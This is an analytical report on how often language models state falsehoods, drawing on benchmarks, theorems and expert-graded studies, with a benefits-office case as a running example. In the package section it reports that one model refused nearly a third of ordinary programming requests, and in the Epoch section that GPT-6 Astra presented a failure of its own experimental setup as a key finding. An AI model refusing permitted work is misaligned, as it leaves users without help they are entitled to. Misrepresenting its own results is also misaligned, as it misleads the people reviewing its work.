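Kalai and colleagues propose that each question in the main benchmarks include the penalty for an error and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, as in the example above. A model that is 80% likely to be right would then average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it would average 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain.

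If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, no model can be best for every use, because a medical service and a quiz game need different amounts of caution. Stating the penalty lets a single model adapt to both. It also makes the test fairer, as it does in school exams that announce such a penalty.

This works only if models respond to the stated penalty, and tests in 2026 gave mixed results. In a case study that Horokh and Rizzo describe, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more when the question offered partial credit for doing so. The study also tested a simple safeguard of asking each model twice and abstaining if the two answers disagreed. This lowered both the hallucination rate and accuracy. It reduced the models' scores when the question did not state the scoring rule, but raised them when it did.

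However, the models did not abstain nearly enough. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that, at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a program that always abstained. Newer models have replaced them, so this result may be out of date.

Moon's own experiments suggest that an increase in abstention can be misleading. They used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, and the penalty for errors had almost no effect.

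Moon tested whether the models disregarded the threshold because they could not estimate their own chances of being right. The test gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes another test of whether models adapt to stated penalties, and Moon summarises the result as almost no change in abstention.

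The model may still contain the information it needs to decide whether to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights just before the first word of a reply, and compared the probability of words that begin an answer with that of words that begin an abstention. This comparison separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in every test, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. A small added program that read the models' internal activity made the right decision 12 percentage points more often.

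A separate program can also decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tested this with Qwen3-14B on a set of trivia questions. Its filter let through more answers than an earlier one, and a smaller share of them were wrong. But such a filter may not transfer to other material. Moon calibrated one on trivia questions and applied it to a different question set, where at a threshold of 75% it did worse than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain". A benefits office would have to test any filter on its own files before relying on it to reduce checking.

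### What the bound leaves open for finished products

The minimum error rate applies to base models, which few organisations use. Post-training can break the calibration that the proof relies on, and the theorem allows for this to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues accept this. In a talk published in December 2025, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

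The simplest way for a model to avoid stating falsehoods is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be useless for drafting Ms Dunn's letter. It is harder to build a model that abstains on the right questions and still answers enough of the others to be worth using.

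Retrieval weakens the argument about rare facts. If the office supplies its own rulebook, the model can copy the 16,000-euro limit from the page, even if that number rarely appeared in training. The search can still fail, and training under right-or-wrong grading then favours a guess. The model may also miscount or misread what it finds. Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on context missing from the request, such as misreading a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. Giving the neighbouring region's savings limit could be such an error if the request left out where Ms Dunn lives.

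The theorem is a good reason to check a base model's statements about obscure facts, but it cannot justify permanently requiring review of a finished product.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach a broader conclusion. They imagine numbering all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the "truth" so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

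The result becomes stronger if the correct answer to each question is defined to differ from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every later one, so each model errs on infinitely many questions. The model's design and the quality of its training data make no difference, because the proof relies only on the model being a computer program.

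The proof's main weakness is that it defines the correct answers in a way that makes the models fail. It shows that no program can be right in every imaginable world, but leaves open whether one could be right about benefits law in the real world. Its definition of hallucination also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output, whereas in Kalai and colleagues' account, saying "I don't know" is the main way to avoid hallucinating.

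A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that the probability of hallucination can be brought as close to zero as desired with enough good data and a suitable algorithm. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result. It gives users little reassurance, because the theorem assumes nothing about patterns in language and the data needed could be far more than anyone could collect. Neither theorem, therefore, is enough to decide whether human review should be required.

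Later writers have overlooked this distinction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof about infinitely many inputs and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and infers that retrieval and "direct human intervention" are indispensable. But a model combined with a search tool is still a computer program, so the proof applies to it too. The proof doesn't cover people, who might miss the model's errors. A case for human review needs evidence that reviewers catch enough errors to justify the time they spend.

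Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines how the impossibility result changes when a program may abstain. The program can then avoid errors, but in some domains it must leave questions unanswered. In a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, for example, no program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, so a program that avoids errors must abstain on some of them. This limit does not apply in simpler systems, such as arithmetic with addition alone. Imamura notes that such worst-case theorems do not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

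Imamura's limit probably has little bearing on Ms Dunn's claim, because looking up a savings limit is very different from deciding every question in a rich mathematical theory. Where Imamura's limit does apply, it supports having a person available for the questions on which a program abstains, which is a different duty from checking every answer the program gives.

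## Benchmark tests of factual accuracy

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often real models state falsehoods, which theorems do not show. The published rates for models tested in 2025 and 2026 run from under 1% to over 70%. Some of that range reflects real differences between models and tasks, but much of it comes from what researchers counted as an error and what they divided the number of errors by.

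### Three error rates from one set of answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models' recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources, and models have to answer without searching. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models.

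The company revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy to separate the models. In the newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Out of every 100 questions, therefore, the model got 79 right and about 12 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9. Three different error rates follow from these figures:

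- 12% of all questions (12 of 100)
- 13% of the questions that it answered in full (12 of 91)
- 57% of the questions that it did not get right (12 of 21)

Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the correct one. Anyone who reads this as the share of all answers that are false will overestimate that share more than fourfold.

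Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It therefore gives wrong answers to at most 4 in every 100 questions, compared with Fable's 12. But it also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon cannot have answered more than about 65% correctly. A tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions.

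A caseworker who can check the regulations might well prefer Gemini's pattern, because looking up a missing answer takes a few minutes, whereas a wrong savings limit may go out in the letter. Someone with no other source would lose many correct answers under that pattern.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports both the share of questions a system answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. With the paper's abstention filter in place, Qwen3-14B answered 31% of the trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Users would have seen a wrong answer to about 4.5% of the questions and a right one to only 26%. These figures depend on the automatic scorer, which marked a correct answer wrong if its wording was not on its list of accepted answers.

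### Recall has improved quickly

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong when the recall test came out in November 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40, 7 points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5.2 has since scored 67 on the harder version of the test.

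Progress between those versions was uneven. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from Fable 5's 65.4% and then the highest on record. However, it attempted more of the questions it could not answer, and its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22% to 24% of all questions, cancelling out the gain in accuracy. Fable 5.2 then halved that share to 12%.

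Training on the public test questions doesn't seem to explain these gains. Artificial Analysis had tested 86 models when it launched the revised version, and their scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

Older recall scores can look alarming because of how researchers chose the questions. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains only short factual questions that one of the company's models had answered incorrectly at least once. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, got 38% of them right. The error rates that Kalai and colleagues gave for two OpenAI models also come from SimpleQA. Both models would have been wrong less often on questions taken at random from ordinary users.

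### Invented links and software packages

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, examined the web links that ten AI products gave as citations. Eight were models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. Their software opened every link. If a link was dead, the software looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and classed the link as invented if the archive had none.

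By this measure, between 3.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 13.3% (Google's deep research agent) of the links were invented. The method can wrongly count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, and it can miss an invented address if the website redirects visitors to another page.

Taken together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links and the eight search models 4.8%. Google's agent produced nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate does not show that deep research makes citations worse. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

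The rate per link also understates how often a reader will encounter invented links. Google's agent gave an average of 113 links per request, so a typical report contained about 15 invented ones. A typical report from OpenAI's agent, with 41 links, contained one or two.

The share of dead links also varied by subject. Rao and colleagues put 2,177 questions from 32 fields to three somewhat newer models and found that 5.4% of links in business answers were dead, compared with 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare. These figures include real pages that have since gone offline, which inconvenience a reviewer but are not evidence that the model invented a source.

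This fault is unusually easy to fix. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their own answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for each. GPT-5.1 went from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. A live link shows only that a page exists. The researchers did not measure how often the page supported the claim, which takes longer to check.

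Programmers face a similar problem with packages, which are ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and publish malicious code under it. Spracklen and colleagues measured how often the models of 2024 invented package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated their experiment in April 2026 by sending the same roughly 40,000 programming requests to five newer models.

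The share of package names that the models invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% and commercial models averaged 5.2%, so commercial models had made almost no progress in two years. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 21.7% in 2024, while the one that Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%.

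The ranking here also depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, but the lowest share of responses containing an invented name (2.15%). The latter share is low mainly because the model refused almost a third of the requests or returned no usable code for them.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared package names with a list from 2025. In November 2026 Churilov checked them against the live registries instead, and every model's rate of invented packages fell by about a fifth. Some packages had been wrongly counted as invented because they were newer than the list, and others because they have one name in the registry and another in program code.

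These results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Two of the five models were small, cheap versions, and Churilov ran three with little or no extended reasoning. None could look up a name before suggesting it. A lookup would catch most invented names, but not those an attacker had already registered. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

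### Answers drawn from documents and data

Retrieval should help most in fields with good document collections, such as law. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases and statutes before answering. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the tools' hallucination rate at 17% to 33%. GPT-4, without a legal database, had a rate of 43% in the same study.

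Retrieval reduced errors but left far too many for a lawyer to skip the check. The definition was also stricter than the one Rao and colleagues used, since a link checker would accept a citation to a real case even if the case held the opposite of what the tool claimed. UNC Law Library quotes the percentages in the present tense, but they come from 2024 products and are poor evidence about the tools law firms use now.

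Some newer legal tests penalise falsehood more heavily. Artificial Analysis runs one with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice, supplied by Harvey, a legal software company. Graders compare each finished document with its source documents, and a material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, however good the rest of the work is. The test covers models doing legal work in general, so its scores cannot show whether research tools have improved since the Stanford study.

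Analysing data is a different task again, because the model has to find the facts in the files. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models databases of hospital records, fitness tracker data or company accounts, but no question to answer. Each model decided what to look for, ran its own queries and wrote up what it found. Another model, GPT-5 mini, then checked how many of 2,058 known facts the findings supported.

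The best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 48%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 37%. Much of the shortfall consists of facts that the models never mentioned, so these scores do not imply error rates of 52% and 63%. Liu and colleagues describe hallucinations as "extremely rare" in their test, but they use the word to mean correct findings that the model remembered from training instead of working out from the data. They compared the usefulness of findings that were not on the checklist but did not verify each one, so the test gives no estimate of how often the models' reports contained falsehoods.

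Checking a summary sentence by sentence will miss omissions. If a model summarises Ms Dunn's file and leaves out the date when she cut her hours, every sentence in the summary may still be true, and the caseworker would have to read the file to notice the omission. Asking the model specific questions may help. Liu and colleagues tested this with only one model, Qwen3-Next, which scored substantially better in most cases when they turned each checklist item into a question.

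### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in front in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

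On a single attempt, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. Under the stricter rule, they passed an average of 85.8% of the families. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best recall but passed 73.7%, according to Faisal, so good recall does not guarantee consistency.

Some drop is unavoidable when 16 answers all have to be right. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each answer, it would pass only about 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The best models passed far more than that, which means that their errors are concentrated in a few families.

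Errors cluster in certain kinds of task, so an office can look for the kinds on which its product fails and concentrate its checking there. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. An office that feeds scanned forms to a model should probably test how well the model reads ticked boxes and handwritten tables before relying on it for either.

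The five best models solved every family at least once, including those they failed under the stricter rule. A manager who tries a product on one file and gets a perfect letter has therefore learned little about how it will handle the next similar file. Running the same file several times with small changes in wording is more informative. If the answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will pass this test.

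These questions are harder for models than most easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%. A person who redoes tasks like these may therefore make more mistakes than the model did. But the two may make different mistakes, so a disagreement between them is still a good reason to check the answer again.

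### From a benchmark rate to an office's rate

The following table gives the main results with what each rate is a share of.

| Task | Models and date | Search or documents | Result | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | None | About 12% wrong | All questions |
| Recall | Gemini 4 Carbon, late 2026 | None | 4% wrong | Questions not answered correctly |
| Web links | Ten products, study published 2026 | Web search | 3.0% to 13.3% invented | Links given |
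| Software packages | Five models, April 2026 | None | 3.63% to 5.02% invented | Packages mentioned |
| Software packages | Same five models | None | 2.15% to 3.39% with an invented name | Responses, including refusals |
| Legal research | Commercial tools, 2024 | Legal database | 17% to 33% false or unsupported | Answers |
| Easy questions | Best five of 18 models, November 2026 | None | 14% with at least one error | Families of 16 answers |

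An office cannot simply use the rate from the row closest to its own work, partly because its requests will differ from the test questions. That difference alone can change the result a great deal. Half of Churilov's programming requests came from a website where programmers post real questions, and a model wrote the other half. With the same five models and the same scoring, the invented share was 2.3% to 3.1% for the real questions and 4.8% to 5.4% for the model-written ones.

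Most benchmarks also score statements one at a time, but a letter contains many. If each letter has ten facts, and each fact has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 26% of letters will contain at least one error. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower, but the faulty letters will more often contain several errors.

The office's product will also differ from the tested model. It may have the office's rulebook, hidden instructions from the supplier and a filter on its answers. Each of these can change the error rate, and the rulebook might raise it if it included the neighbouring region's rules. None of the benchmarks in the table measures how often a model applies the wrong region's savings limit to someone like Ms Dunn.

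The office can measure its own rate instead. It could take 300 closed cases in which staff have already established the facts, have the product draft a letter for each, and count the letters that contain a false statement. If there were none, the office could be about 95% confident that the true rate for similar cases was below 1%. If there were nine, the best estimate would be 3%, and the true rate would probably lie between 1.5% and 5.5%. Staff would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model, which can happen often. Artificial Analysis tested three versions of Claude Fable in about six months.

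## Expert-graded tests of subject knowledge

The best models' recall scores in late 2026 were high enough that "lacks subject knowledge" cannot simply mean they know few facts. Questions with one-line answers test little besides recall, so some researchers have given models whole cases or assignments and compared the results with what experts produce or expect. Models do very well on some of these tests and badly on others, and much of the difference seems to come from how much information the researchers supply with the task.

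### Diagnosing simulated patients

The strongest evidence against the complaint comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors. It correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system scored 80% on more typical emergency cases and the physicians 47%.

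An earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), turns 304 published cases into simulated encounters. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary of the patient, then decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system requests. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model then compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

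MAI-DxO had to choose which tests to run, which is much closer to practice than answering a multiple-choice exam. A student may recognise the right disease in a list of five and still not know which test would reveal it. MAI-DxO's score therefore reflects some knowledge of how to investigate a case, as well as recall.

Physicians working without textbooks or web searches diagnosed only 22% of the hard cases correctly, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The 14-point difference suggests that part of the doctors' disadvantage came from having to recall rare diseases from memory. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The panel arrangement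 added a further gain, which averaged 11 percentage points in the 2025 preprint.

The comparison favors the system because the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals usually give cases like these to specialists or teams. The study shows that MAI-DxO has more knowledge of rare diseases than a generalist with a search engine, but leaves open whether it has more knowledge of an obscure heart condition than a cardiologist.

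The hard cases also all involve patients whose illness was unusual enough to publish. None of the patients was healthy, so nobody could count false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases but raise many false alarms among ordinary patients. The emergency cases are a better guide to everyday work. The physicians came closer on those, although the gap was still 33 points.

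Memorisation is another possible problem, because the journal published its cases and newer models may have been trained on them. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the system scored almost as well on the emergency cases. Those came from hospital admissions data, which is less likely to have been in the training data with the answers attached.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to study that question with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Unlike the Gatekeeper, real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and leave before test results arrive.

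### Work that has to meet an employer's standard

Most professional work can't be checked against an answer key, as a diagnosis can. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received roughly the context that a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

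Epoch scored the models' output against a list of what it would expect from an employee, where 100% would mean it could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, partly because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it, and someone would still have to find and fix the faults.

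In November Epoch tested newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. An office that chose between them by benchmark score would have missed this difference in the quality of their work.

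The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds, because Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, leaving the ones that models still fail. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. Two Claude models also reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, which many employers would consider good enough. The 11 tasks, all from one research group, are a small sample of office work.

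The faults themselves are more informative than the score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their replies too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models could do.

A fact-checker could have confirmed the 22% figure and passed the report. If asked, the model could presumably have explained that a reply cut short is little evidence of ability, but it didn't apply that knowledge to its own surprising result. An experienced researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would first suspect the setup.

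The models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced an overcrowded chart, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple one. In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be wary of having a model approve its own drafts.

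The criticisms from Epoch's graders concern poor choice of method, a weak sense of what matters to the reader, and failure to review a first attempt, rather than missing facts. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, reached a compatible view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He considers the model close to expert level at much computer work and writes that its remaining unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe. This is one user's impression, and Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors on recall tests.

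Faults of this kind are hard for a reviewer to catch. A letter about Ms Dunn's claim could state every fact in her file correctly but leave the one that decides it until the fourth paragraph. Oregon's list of names, dates and amounts would not reveal the problem. The caseworker would have to know the job well enough to recognise which fact decides a carer's allowance claim.

### Comparing finished work with a professional's

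OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, gives much more favourable results. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished example of each, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation compare a model's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or whether they are about equally good.

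In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under 48% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI is testing its own products and counts ties as successes, but the upward trend is fairly clear. On such well-specified tasks, experts now usually judge a model's work to be at least as good as an experienced colleague's.

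Models do well on GDPval but fail every task at Epoch partly because the two tests use different standards. GDPval compares a model with a professional's single attempt, which may fall below that person's usual standard, while Epoch compares it with everything the employer wants. Expert judgement is also less consistent than scores reported to a decimal place imply, since two human graders in the original GDPval study agreed only about 71% of the time.

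A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. In the 2025 study, the experts classed roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category for output that would do real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. An employer might prefer a worker who is consistently slightly below average to one who is usually excellent but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that GDPval is wrong to choose its fields by share of the economy, because AI's impact is concentrated in a few areas. Their own test deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for an investor who wants to follow the most advanced models. For a benefits office, GDPval's selection is an advantage because it includes social workers and compliance officers.

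Scores on the Remote Labor Index are far lower. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work on a whole freelance project with a paid professional's, and judge whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, against 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. GPT-5.5, which won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, scored 6.3%.

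The index is good evidence about replacing freelancers but rather weak evidence about subject knowledge, so GPT-5.5's result does not show that it lacks 94% of the knowledge that freelancers have. The projects include architecture, 3D modelling, animation and audio, and an agent has to produce working files in specialist formats. A model can know a great deal about architecture and still fail to export a usable building plan. The index's creators examined failures in 2025 and found many incomplete projects and corrupted or empty files, as well as poor-quality work.

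### Health advice marked against doctors' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is easier to interpret for a single field. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. For each one, doctors listed what a good reply should include or avoid and gave each item points, with negative points for harmful content. The 262 doctors who took part had practised in 60 countries. A model marks the replies against these lists, so the experts set the standard but do not read each answer. OpenAI found that this automatic marker agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another.

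GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, earned 32% of the available points. OpenAI's o3 earned 60% in spring 2025, and GPT-5 earned 67% that August. The models did comparatively well at recognising emergencies and at adjusting their language to a doctor or a patient. They did worse at asking for information the user had left out and at adapting advice to local diseases, medicines and equipment.

OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies themselves, some from scratch and some with a model's replies to work from. The doctors' edits raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, but not of replies from April 2025 models. This result is limited because the doctors saw only the conversation. In a clinic they would also know the patient, and could add facts that the test's criteria don't reward.

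In April 2026 OpenAI followed this with HealthBench Professional, a harder test built around requests from clinicians. The company reported that its product for clinicians scored higher than replies written by doctors who had web access and unlimited time. It is no longer fair to say that the best systems lack medical knowledge when answering text-based questions that include the relevant details.

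### Where knowledge is lost between model and user

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well ordinary people could get that knowledge out of a model. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a young man who develops a sudden, terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would, often a search engine.

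When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

The conversation records show that participants often left out important details. In more than half of a sample of 30 conversations, the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition at some point in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, well below 94.9%. This first drop occurred because the models were answering incomplete questions.

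The second, larger loss occurred in the many conversations where the right condition appeared on the screen but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only around a third of all their suggestions were correct. Participants without medical training had little basis for choosing between them, and wrong advice from a model can mislead even doctors.

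Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients did considerably better than the real people, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. MAI-DxO's score of 83% therefore calls for caution, because its Gatekeeper is also a language model and answers every question clearly from a complete file. The system could well score lower in a hospital trial, even if its medical knowledge is as good as the simulation suggests.

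The three models date from 2024, and newer ones ask more follow-up questions, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or panic. The study is still the clearest demonstration that a knowledgeable model and a person together can perform far worse than the model alone. Whether requiring human involvement improves results depends on the person's ability to supply what the model is missing and recognise a good answer.

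A caseworker is better placed than Bean's participants on both counts, but can still leave out information the model needs. If the caseworker types "carer, reduced hours, 12,000 euros in savings" and forgets to name the region, the model may give a competent answer to a different question.

### Information that training does not supply

Even a highly capable model has some gaps in subject knowledge, because its training data cannot include rules written after training ended or facts that exist only in an office's files.

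In a study presented in 2025, Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren measured how well models handle events after their training. They generated questions from each day's news between 2020 and 2024 and had models answer them without seeing the articles. Average accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from about 65% to about 51% over the period, ending close to chance. Giving the models older news articles helped, but accuracy still declined over time. The models had to predict events, which is harder than looking up a current benefit rate. A search tool that finds the latest official notice would remove most of the difficulty, but only if the model runs a search, and a model that learned last year's rate has no obvious reason to run one.

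**Local law and practice.** National and regional rules often share names and subject matter, and more is usually written about the larger place. In early 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, compared models' answers about UK public services with the government's own guidance. An answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B described the £500 Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland. The grant exists and the amount is right, but Scotland has its own scheme. The error in Ms Dunn's savings limit was of the same kind. One example does not give an error rate, and Qwen3-32B is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so an office should test its own product on questions where the local rule differs from the better-known one.

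**An organisation's private facts.** OpenAI came close to measuring the effect of missing private facts with GDPval. It shortened the instructions for some tasks to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files or what the finished document should look like. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened versions because it had trouble working out the missing context. Most requests at work are closer to the shortened versions, because people leave out facts that their colleagues know but the model does not. Epoch's models had only as much context as a new employee and, unlike a new employee, could not ask a colleague, which may account for some of their poor results.

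**Languages with little text.** OpenAI had professionals translate a broad exam, covering subjects from law to medicine, into 14 languages. GPT-5 scored about 90% in French, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa. The questions were the same in each language, so the model evidently had much of the knowledge but could not use all of it in Yoruba. This gap is less permanent than the others, because better training can shrink it without anyone supplying new facts. The exam is also weak evidence of a model's knowledge of Nigerian law or medical practice, because its questions were translated from an American exam.

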